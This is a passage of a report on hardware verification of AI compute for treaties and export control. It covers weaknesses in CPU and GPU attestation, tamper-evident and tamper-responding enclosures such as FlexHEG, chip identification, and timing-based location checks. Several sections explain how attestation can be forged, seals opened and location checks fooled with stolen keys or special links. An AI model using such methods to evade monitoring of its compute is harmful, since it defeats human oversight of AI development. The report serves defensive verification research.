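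The inspector could ask for a separate report from each of the firm's 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU has its own key, so the firm could not use one GPU's report for all of them. But a GPU's signature is no evidence that the software sending it commands is approved. The firm could put every GPU into confidential mode, collect 10,000 genuine reports, and control the GPUs from unprotected machines whose CPU reports it had forged.

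To prevent a single failure like this, Apple requires attestation for its servers in Google's data centres to rest on two independent vendors. The Nvidia result shows that collecting signatures from two vendors isn't enough. The two reports also have to be tied together so that a forger would need both vendors' keys.

### The vendors' answer

Intel responded that TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Fixing existing chips may not be possible anyway, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the part of a CPU's behaviour that the manufacturer can update after sale. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers used encryption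 that varied with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up this stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, argues that the attacks confirm the vendors' decision to exclude physical access from the threat model. This is a fair answer to a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good physical security, but it is no use to a regulator whose rule applies to companies that run their own data centres. The regulator would be using the product outside its stated limits, so it could not expect a patch and would have no grounds for complaint. Requiring up-to-date firmware would not help either, since Chuang and colleagues' Intel machines met that requirement.

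Some cryptocurrency networks have tried to rely on attestation from machines whose owners might cheat. They let anyone join with a computer that can attest, wherever it is, and use the TEE so that members do not have to trust one another. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several of these networks. On one, Secret, all the validating machines shared a master key, so extracting the secrets of one machine exposed the whole network's data. An inspection scheme that stored one shared secret on every monitored server would have the same weakness.

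### Forging reports without opening the server

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needed no physical access. The attackers controlled only the software on an AMD server, including the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. They made the CPU's security processor indicate that protection was on when the table that controls access to protected memory had never been set up correctly. They could then read and change the contents of a confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has issued firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

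Researchers published at least two other attacks on AMD's system in 2026. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the same security processor into writing values the attacker chose. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's SEV, cannot guarantee a virtual machine's integrity when simultaneous multithreading is on. This common setting lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once.

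The most troubling result for an inspector comes from Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. AMD designed its attestation keys so that a chip with old, flawed firmware cannot pretend to have installed an update. Each chip has a secret root seed, from which it derives a separate secret for each firmware version. In simplified form:

s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

Here s_v is the secret for version v and H is a hash function. A chip that runs version 20 receives s_20 and can hash it to compute s_19, but it cannot invert H to get s_21. If AMD fixes a flaw in version 21, an inspector who accepts only version 21 is safe from anyone who has exploited version 20. The root seed is the start of the chain, so whoever has it can compute the secret for every version.

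Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, which lets them produce valid attestation reports for any firmware version. A Milan chip whose seed had leaked would also pass WhatsApp's check of the patch level in AMD's certificate. Shen and Qin recommend changes to the chip's permanent startup code, key derivation and fuse hardware. Most of these changes look more useful for future chips than for those already in servers.

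The series of attacks on AMD processors does not show that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent mechanism but gave up because Intel has not documented it.

### What testers found on the H100

Gu and colleagues studied the traffic between the CPU and an H100 and found several weaknesses, though they did not forge a GPU report. The driver controls the GPU through messages in memory that the host can also read. It encrypts the content of each message but leaves the metadata exposed, including sequence numbers and the pointers that mark which message comes next. Someone who controls the host can use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might also reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers. The signals that tell the driver when the GPU has finished erasing memory are also unprotected, and the time a transfer takes partly reveals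 its size.

The inspector should worry about the tampering rather than the leaks that would most concern a bank, because the firm already knows its own secrets. If the host drops a command, the GPU may not do what the attested program told it to do, even though every hash in the report would still match. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not claim a working attack.

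Gu and colleagues, as outsiders, could not tell whether the 1,042 register positions that stay readable in confidential mode are harmless. These are only 0.02 per cent of the total, compared with 7.94 per cent in ordinary mode. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, is a bigger unknown. It handles users' data, model weights and the programs. Because its main components are closed, the researchers could only infer how Nvidia protects this traffic, and they recorded its security as unknown. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

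Blackwell servers add a component that attestation does not yet cover, the program that manages the switch connecting the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines Nvidia's B300, on which the host machine manages that switch. A customer can check the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' mode and whether the links appear healthy, but the signed evidence leaves out that program, its settings and its routing tables. An inspector would need these to establish which GPUs can exchange data.

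### Reports from a machine that does not exist

Even if the chip had no flaws, the inspector would still have to trust the chip's maker. Suppose that someone at Nvidia, or a government that can give Nvidia orders, generates a new key pair on a laptop and has the company's certificate authority certify it as belonging to an H100. The laptop can then sign a report with the inspector's nonce and any measurements its user chooses. The inspector would accept the report as coming from a real H100, because the certificates lead back to Nvidia's root, the signature is valid, and the measurements match Nvidia's reference values.

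None of the attacks described above involved a dishonest chipmaker, but every user of attestation has to assume that the maker is honest and careful. *AMD SEV-SNP* says its users assume that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, that it keeps its root keys secure, that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its certificate service issues genuine certificates. The 2026 attacks have already cast doubt on the security processor.

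How much this matters in a treaty depends on which country's law the chipmaker is under. If Chinese inspectors examined an American firm, the signatures would come from a company under American law. If American inspectors examined a Chinese firm that used Nvidia's chips, the Chinese government might instead fear that Nvidia would fabricate a report of banned software on a Chinese server. A register of each chip's certificate would help against invented chips, because inspectors could reject any certificate that did not belong to a chip they had counted, but it would not help against maker-signed firmware that reported false hashes.

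Baker and colleagues point out that hardware security research often distrusts the factory but trusts the designer. Inspectors from a rival state may trust neither. They would have to check both that the chips match the published design and that the design has no backdoor. To do so, they could strip down a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer, though a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. The two sides could also compute the reference values together instead of accepting the maker's.

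### Why AI chips are hard to secure

Baker and colleagues list six problems with the security features of AI chips, including distrust of suppliers and the industry's security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies develop AI chips, citing experts who told them that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that the chips lack a region reserved entirely for security, which would be simpler to protect.

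Better habits could improve the record and the development process, but the remaining problems are harder to fix. Security often reduces speed or delays a release, as Intel's choice of memory encryption illustrates. The prover controls the building where the chips run. A serious hardware flaw might require replacing millions of chips. On-chip verification makes these problems worse because the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it, so a company that wants to strengthen the evidence may have to redesign or delay its main product.

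iPhones provide some evidence that security can hold against a device's owner. In the early 2010s, iPhone owners regularly defeated the secure boot on their own phones. Baker and colleagues cite a finding that publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. But phone owners have far smaller budgets than states, and a state would not publish its methods.

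Baker and colleagues do not rule out that existing on-chip mechanisms are secure enough despite these problems. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make that hard to believe for a server held by a hostile owner.

### Where attestation is good enough

Attestation is more useful when the party with a reason to cheat cannot easily reach the hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that a cloud company's guarded data centre is harder to attack because an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party run the TEE, so that neither the developer nor the auditor has physical access. This arrangement would suit a safety test, which may need only one rented server, but it is less practical for a company that trains models on thousands of GPUs in its own buildings.

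Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users have begun to check whether a machine is in a secure cloud site. A stricter option is to accept only CPUs on a list of those known to be in such sites. The list would also limit the damage from a stolen key, because a key from one CPU cannot be used to impersonate another. To hide work on 100 GPUs, the firm would have to attack the CPUs in 13 servers, whereas without attestation it would only have to write a false log entry. At three minutes per server, the attacks would take about 40 minutes, plus the time to open the machines and install the device. The expense would not stop a determined firm, but whoever did the work could become a witness.

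Firmware updates help against software attacks. After AMD fixed the flaw behind Fabricked, an inspector could refuse reports from any server not running the fixed firmware. But AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and published its guidance in April 2026. A firm that found the flaw independently could have forged reports throughout those eight months. Updates also cannot make a leaked root seed secret again.

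Revocation works only if the maker learns that someone has stolen the key. A researcher will report the theft, but a firm that has taken a key from its own server will keep quiet, so the inspector should not treat a clean revocation check as evidence that the key is safe.

Attestation is therefore a reasonable basis for rules when an independent cloud company holds the chips. When the suspect holds them, attestation is a poor basis unless seals, inspections or other physical monitoring support it.

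| Adversary | What they control | What a valid report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker or dishonest employee without access to the hardware | Some of the software on the host | Strong evidence of what loaded, if the firmware is current |
| Developer that rents servers from an independent cloud company | The programs and data it loads | Strong evidence, unless the cloud company's staff help it cheat |
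| Dishonest cloud company that does not tamper with the hardware | All the host's software and the motherboard's firmware | Good evidence on patched machines; none on a machine with a known way to forge reports |
| Firm that runs its own servers | Everything above, plus physical access | Weak evidence alone; more useful with a list of chips and regular inspections |
| State with specialist laboratories | Everything above, plus money, time and unpublished attacks | Little by itself; a lead to check against other evidence |
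| State that can direct the chipmaker | The keys that certify chips and sign firmware | Nothing by itself, because the chip may not exist |

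## Can AI hardware be built so that tampering shows?

Somebody has to open the server to attack a CPU's encrypted memory with an interposer. The translation firm can do this in private because the server is in its own building. With a seal on the lid, the inspector could see on her next visit that someone had opened the machine, though the seal would not stop the firm from opening it. Seals don't help against an attack like Fabricked, which needs only software.

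### Seals, payment terminals and key vaults

No device can keep out an attacker with enough time and tools, although manufacturers sometimes call their devices "tamper-proof". It is therefore more useful to describe hardware by what happens when someone tampers with it. Tamper-evident hardware shows a visible trace of the interference, while tamper-responding hardware senses it and erases its secrets or disables itself.

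The International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional metal seal is tamper-evident. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container and closes the ends inside a small metal cap. The agency has already photographed the scratches on the cap's inner surface. The seal reveals tampering only if an inspector later returns, cuts the wire and takes the cap back to compare it with the photograph. A thief could fit a new cap but would have to copy the scratches.

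A payment terminal is tamper-responding. Its designers, like an AI inspector, must guard against the person who holds the device, because shop staff may be dishonest. Switches and a fine conductive mesh surround the part that handles PINs and keys. If someone drills through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit erases the keys and the terminal can no longer take payments. Under the card industry's standard, PCI PTS, laboratories attack a terminal and score the time, skill and equipment they needed.

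Hardware security modules protect more valuable keys in the same way, such as those of banks and certificate authorities. The North American standard for them, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. At level 3, the module must erase its keys when someone opens a cover, and at level 4 it must detect an attempt to get in from any direction. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines, and found no public report of anyone breaking them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model, but they did so through its software. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they would resist an attack by a state.

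### A sealed unit for an AI chip

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple want to adapt this kind of enclosure to AI chips. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the first design for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA then commissioned a longer version, which appeared in 2025.

The unit's second processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors the AI chip. It can read everything that passes in or out, block it, or encrypt it for a particular recipient. The inspector has to trust only the enclosure and this processor, whose design would be public.

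In the most ambitious version, a training run would go like this:

1. The guarantee processors in the cluster exchange keys, so that only the chips on an agreed list can read one another's data.
2. The firm's software declares each operation as it happens, for example that the chip is multiplying two particular blocks of numbers.
3. The guarantee processor recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results and compares them with the contents of the chip's memory.
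4. It joins the declarations into a compute graph, a record of how each block of data came from earlier ones, and checks the graph against the rule.
5. It signs a short certificate, for example that the model with a certain hash took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

The inspector receives the certificate and learns nothing else about the model. The same method could certify how much data the firm trained on, whether it used reinforcement learning, or whether it ran a required safety test. The processors could also encrypt the finished weights so that only listed chips can run them.

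To avoid double-counting FLOP, the design has each unit keep a table with one row per chip and attach the table to whatever it sends. For each row, the recipient keeps the larger of its own figure and the sender's. In the earlier example of two GPUs that merge their results twice, both tables end with two units for each GPU, which gives the correct total of four. A table for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

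The firm might still bring in a partly trained model disguised as ordinary data, which would reset the count. Petrie and Aarne would therefore either require an auditor to examine any large amount of data before it enters or delay the data. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a firm that kept restarting from its own saved weights would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

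Methods for checking other rules are further from working. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each unit to store. The units would have to summarise the record together, and somebody has yet to invent summaries that still reveal a violation.

### Sensing an intruder

The enclosure's wall contains a thin, winding conductor. A circuit keeps measuring the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden changes in temperature, and voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances of the power supply that make a processor skip a security check. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off, and in the 2024 design, a dead battery also triggers the response.

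How a unit should respond to tampering depends on what it has to prove. If it only certifies past work, it can erase its signing key so that it can no longer certify anything. Units could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would examine any that stopped sending it.

A promise about future work needs more than evidence of tampering, because a state that left an agreement could cut out the guarantee processor and use the chip freely. The chip would have to disable itself before it could be used this way. One method is to spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and design its circuits to stop working when they are triggered. Antifuses are tiny links that conduct permanently once a high voltage is applied. Alternatively, capacitors on the circuit board could destroy the chip with a surge. A third proposal is to burn the chip with nanothermite, which Petrie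 and colleagues admit could complicate manufacturing and raise safety concerns.

### Changing the rules later

The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least k of n listed parties have signed it. If three of five must sign, for example, no party can change the rules alone. Larger changes could require more signatures, and an update could change the list of parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses who those parties might be.

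An owner who disliked a new rule could refuse to install the firmware that enforces it. To prevent this, each chip could require a new licence about every three months, which would state the oldest firmware version the chip may run. Owners would then worry that the rules might keep getting stricter, so the designers suggest a fallback version that owners could always run, such as one that only limits cluster size. But if that version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

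### Adding the unit to old chips or building it into new ones

| | Added to existing chips | Built into new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | On a plug-in card or in a replacement network card | On the AI chip or its circuit board |
| Enclosure | Around a board, server or rack | Possibly around the chip alone |
| Way to disable the chip | Capacitors | Antifuses inside the chip |
| Main weakness | Easier to separate from the chip, and someone could divert chips before the unit is fitted | Needs the manufacturer's help and leaves chips already sold unprotected |
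| Timing, as Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 | 2 to 4 years, if it proves easy to integrate | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

The version for existing chips matters most if an agreement comes suddenly or covers countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. Petrie and Aarne would start with a tamper-evident enclosure and a modified network card, and leave disabling mechanisms for later.

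### Cooling and repairing a sealed box

Existing level 4 modules give off little heat, whereas Nvidia's B200 can draw 1,200 watts. A solid metal enclosure could carry the heat out through its wall, but thickness is a problem. Petrie and colleagues calculate the temperature difference across 2 centimetres of copper above a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres:

difference = power × thickness ÷ (area × conductivity)

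700 × 0.02 ÷ (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 43 °C

If the outside of the copper were at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, and the joints between the parts would make it hotter. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the chip would be 73 °C hotter than the outside of the copper. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because heat spreads sideways in copper and a B200 has two large dies, but the wall would still have to be thin. Alternatively, coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall. For air cooling, the designers suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

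The need for repairs also limits how large a sealed enclosure can be. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and the company traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Many such faults need only a restart. But if 5 per cent of GPUs needed replacing each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 2.5 per cent chance (0.95^72) of lasting a year without losing one, and would lose about 13 over four years.

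The owner could leave dead GPUs in place and buy spares, about 18 per cent of the rack in this example. If each unit held only one GPU, staff could swap the whole unit instead, but such a unit is harder to design and has to fit each type of server. Inspectors would have to watch repairs in either case, since the owner could use a repair as an excuse to open a machine.

### False alarms

Suppose a firm has 100,000 sealed chips, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of a false alarm from a worn battery, a faulty sensor or a knock. That makes 1,000 false alarms a year. If each destroys a $30,000 chip, the firm loses $30 million a year, or 4 per cent of the price of the chips over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if regulations required it, so these losses would use up most of even the larger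 allowance.

If the alarm only erases a key, the chip survives. Taking each affected chip out of service for a week would reduce the firm's computing by about 0.02 per cent. The larger burden would be sending someone whom both sides accept to examine three units a day and issue new keys.

False alarms would also help a cheat hide real break-ins. With 1,000 false alarms expected a year, the count would vary by about 30 by chance, so 50 real break-ins would be hard to notice unless the inspector examined every unit. If alarms destroy chips, a hostile state might also try to set them off across a rival's data centre. Petrie and colleagues list protection against such an attack as a requirement, but they have not shown how to meet it.

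### Keeping up with the data

A guarantee processor has to handle data as fast as the AI chip sends it. On an H100, NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 simple operations, and compare this with the chip's top speed on 8-bit integers:

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4 per cent

The same work would take about 11 per cent for traffic to the chip's on-package memory and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. These figures are rough, and dedicated circuits might lower them. Authenticating only randomly chosen blocks would take less work. If the units check one block in 100, a firm that alters 300 blocks has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of escaping detection. But the traffic would no longer be secret, and a firm that needed to alter only one block would probably succeed.

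Encryption doesn't establish what the data represent. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the chip's arithmetic. It would be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing blocks on a Blackwell GPU, so it could repeat at most about half a per cent of the work, which is enough to catch frequent false declarations.

Another limitation is that NVLink traffic bypasses the network card they favour, which carries about 100 gigabytes per second between servers in the fastest current models. The enclosure would therefore have to surround every GPU that NVLink joins, or the guarantee processor would miss much of the exchange between GPUs. In Nvidia's newest systems that means enclosing a whole rack, which is the hardest size of enclosure to keep sealed.

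### When neither side trusts the other's factory

If one side makes the guarantee processor, the other will suspect a backdoor. Both also need to know that the chip in a server today is the one they approved.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, helps identify a chip by using small differences that arise in manufacture. When a common type of memory cell powers on, it settles on 0 or 1 depending on tiny irregularities in its transistors. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts. After correcting the few cells whose values change between starts, the chip can compute a secret key from the pattern, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off.

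An enclosure can also be a PUF. The unit computes its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so if someone drills a hole, those properties change and the unit can no longer compute the key. This design needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can react in about a millisecond. When the chip uses the key, the key also has to pass through wires and registers, where an attacker with a fine enough probe might read it.

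When a chip's design is open, both sides can inspect it for backdoors. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and Petrie and Aarne suggest it as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together, is an open root of trust meant to be built into larger data-centre chips. Neither design monitors AI work, and putting Caliptra into a GPU doesn't open the rest of the GPU to inspection.

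The two sides must still check that the factory built the published design, by stripping down and scanning a random sample of chips. As in Shavit's inspections, a sample of 300 would probably include a bad chip if 1 per cent of the batch had a backdoor. If the factory altered only 13 chips in 100,000, the sample would miss all of them 96 per cent of the time. Destroying 300 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which is a good reason to put the verification functions in a small separate processor that is cheaper to destroy. Baker and colleagues also list matching a scanned layout to the code that describes the design as an unsolved research problem.

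| Method | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PUF | Recognises a chip recorded earlier and exposes a substitute | Whether the chip had a backdoor from the start |
| Open design | Lets both sides search the same design for flaws | Whether the factory followed it |
| Destructive sampling | Tests whether the factory followed it | A few altered chips, and changes made after the sampling |
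| Three processors from different makers | Lets two outvote one with a backdoor | Two makers under the same influence |

The methods work best together. Inspectors could record the PUF identity of every chip in a batch, destroy a sample, and later confirm that the chips in the firm's servers came from the rest of the batch.

The 2026 working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that avoids most of this work. It uses guards, controlled access and wiring inspections instead of in-depth examination of the silicon, and it does not rely on PUFs, seals or signing keys as the only defence against tampering. This approach seems sounder for the next few years, although it requires a lasting foreign presence at the site.

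### What exists in late 2026

Seals, payment terminals and level 4 modules are already on sale, but for AI chips there are only early demonstrations. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Nobody is known to have publicly tested a complete FlexHEG around a chip used for frontier training.

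Most of the known money is philanthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a grant round devoted to the idea, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call from the grant-maker Longview, offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects total about 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed programme.

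The designers wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's tracker lists physical security and audits as "not on track". Lucid, which develops verification technology, plans to install a full system in a working data centre and pay a team to attack it within 18 months. This is a company's plan to test its own product, but a paid attack would be more informative than another design.

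### Would seals and cameras be enough?

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking past work, because an inspector only has to notice large-scale tampering. Data centres already have cameras, and seals are cheap. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by one of FlexHEG's designers, proposes combining attestation with verifiable control over who enters and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties can access.

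The more servers the firm opens, the more likely it is to be caught. Suppose its 10,000 GPUs sit in 1,250 sealed servers, the inspector examines a tenth of the seals, and one break-in in ten leaves a mark she would notice. Each server the firm opens then has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. To hide work on 100 GPUs, the firm has to open 13 servers and has about a 12 per cent chance of being caught. To use 3,900 GPUs, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at full speed, it has to open 488 and has a 99 per cent chance of being caught.

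This argument relies on each break-in carrying a separate risk of leaving a mark. A state could practise on identical seals until it learned to open them without a trace, and then none of the 488 would show a mark. Petrie and Aarne cite evidence that people have defeated older seals used in arms control. A state that helped to design the enclosure could also leave a weakness in it, for example to a particular kind of laser. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop that included hardware security researchers, lists protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. FlexHEG's designers have become less confident. In 2024, they thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, and in 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that it probably could, at an unknown cost per device.

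The strength of this protection depends mostly on how long an attacker needs to tamper with each server undetected. If it takes a specialist a week per server, tampering with 488 servers would take more than nine years of work, done in front of cameras and by people who might talk. If it takes three minutes per server, the whole job would take about 24 hours of work. Nobody can estimate the time needed until skilled attackers have tried real enclosures, so for now seals and cameras look adequate against a company that wants to divert thousands of GPUs, but unproven against a state or a small diversion.

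Tamper-evident seals also can't stop a state that no longer cares about being caught. In December 2002, North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The seals worked as intended, since everyone knew what had happened, but North Korea still had a working reactor. With AI chips, only hardware that disables itself could prevent a state from keeping working equipment in the same way.

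## Can a chip prove where it is?

Seals and cameras protect only the sites that inspectors know about. If the translation firm moves some of its GPUs elsewhere, the inspector needs another way to find out. One option is to have each chip help prove its location.

Most work on this idea comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Ansari points out that the restrictions provide no way to detect that a buyer in a third country has passed the chips on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000, the number the translation firm owns. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade,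 found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

Satellite navigation signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. They are also easy to fake. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite an attack that did so for about $200. They recommend measuring communication delays instead, which gives a much less precise location but is harder to cheat.

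### From delay to distance

Suppose an export licence allows the firm to run its GPUs in Johor, in the south of Malaysia. The verifier sets up a server, called a landmark, across the border in Singapore. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends a GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that GPU.
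4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the GPU could be from the landmark.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the GPU within 1,000 km of Singapore. The nearest Chinese cities, on the island of Hainan, are almost 2,000 km away, so the GPU is not in China.

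The firm can delay a reply to make a GPU look further away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the GPU is near, while a slow one could come from a distant GPU or from a nearby one on a bad connection. The nonce and the signature rule out a reply prepared in advance or sent by a different computer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies already use such timings to check which country holds their data, and that the challenge is knowing whether the replies are genuine. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a study of cloud computing, considers locating data this way pointless because cloud companies keep copies in several places. The method suits GPUs better because a GPU can only be in one place at a time.

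The time the GPU takes to sign also counts towards the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so a CPU has to do it for them. The CPU must pass on only messages that the GPU has signed. If it had a copy of the GPU's key, it could answer the landmark from Johor while the GPU worked in Shenzhen.

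Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, faster than light in fibre. A firm with a suitable radio or satellite link could therefore reply in time from beyond the fibre limit. At the higher speed, a 10-millisecond round trip gives a limit of 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan. No link can exceed this speed, but honest owners would find a limit based on it harder to satisfy. After some experiments with real internet timings, Brass and Aarne expect chips close to a landmark would often reply too slowly, perhaps more than half the time.

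### Narrowing the area

Timing from one landmark places the GPU inside a circle, and timing from a second can reduce the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart, and their timings show that the GPU is within 1,000 km of the first and 800 km of the second. The GPU must be where the circles overlap, an area about 300 km wide and 990 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten this area.

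Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route, which makes the circles larger. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Even with no other delays, timing the message at a landmark in New York would show only that the sender was within 11,050 km, an area covering more than half the Earth.

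Because the distances between landmarks are known, timing messages between them makes it possible to allow for normal delays. The unsigned outline suggests using the fastest of about 20 replies and reading the distance from a curve that covers about 95 per cent of the landmarks' measurements. This gives smaller circles, but the GPU may lie outside them. The firm might also make a GPU seem closer than it is by using dark fibre, spare cable reserved for its own traffic, to avoid the detours and queues that slow the landmarks' messages.

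Some methods treat the delay as an estimate of the distance instead of an upper limit. The firm could then slow its replies to one landmark to make the chip appear farther away from it. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) warns that older methods focus on removing noise and are very vulnerable to people who deliberately break the rules. Its method adds signatures to the timing messages and is designed to give the right answer even if many participants are dishonest.

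The outline cites tests that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That would be accurate enough for Johor, but not for distinguishing Gdansk in Poland from Russian Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. The outline recommends more landmarks near sensitive borders, including in Taiwan, and perhaps authenticated satellite signals for data centres near those borders.

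### What the check misses

Smuggling usually happens in transit, but a GPU can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the landmark cannot locate it in a port or warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking reply delays first, then using a video tour or a site visit if something looks wrong. It warns that a firm could stage the video or generate it with AI.

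If a GPU doesn't reply, the landmark can't detect whether the GPU has failed, a firewall has blocked the message, or the firm has sold the GPU. If 1 per cent of the firm's 10,000 GPUs are normally out of service, 100 missing replies would look ordinary, yet 100 GPUs are enough for a run that breaks the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The inspector would need a list of the chips that should reply and a deadline after which the firm has to produce any that haven't. The outline also recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone, because network trouble can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be. A lasting change in a GPU's usual delay may mean that someone has moved the GPU or that the data centre has changed its internet provider.

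A stolen GPU key defeats the check. The firm could extract a GPU's key, leave it on a cheap computer in Johor and send the GPU to China, and the landmark would still receive prompt, correctly signed replies. To move 100 GPUs, the firm would have to extract 100 keys. The TEE.fail attack relied on a stolen Intel key, so it would not by itself defeat a location check that requires the GPU's own signature. The reply would still have to travel from wherever the GPU was. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of by a key. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

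Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the landmark's measurements would be no different. A separate US bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Location helps the translation firm's inspector show that declared chips have not been moved to an undeclared site, but she still has to account for their computing time.

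### Cost and early trials

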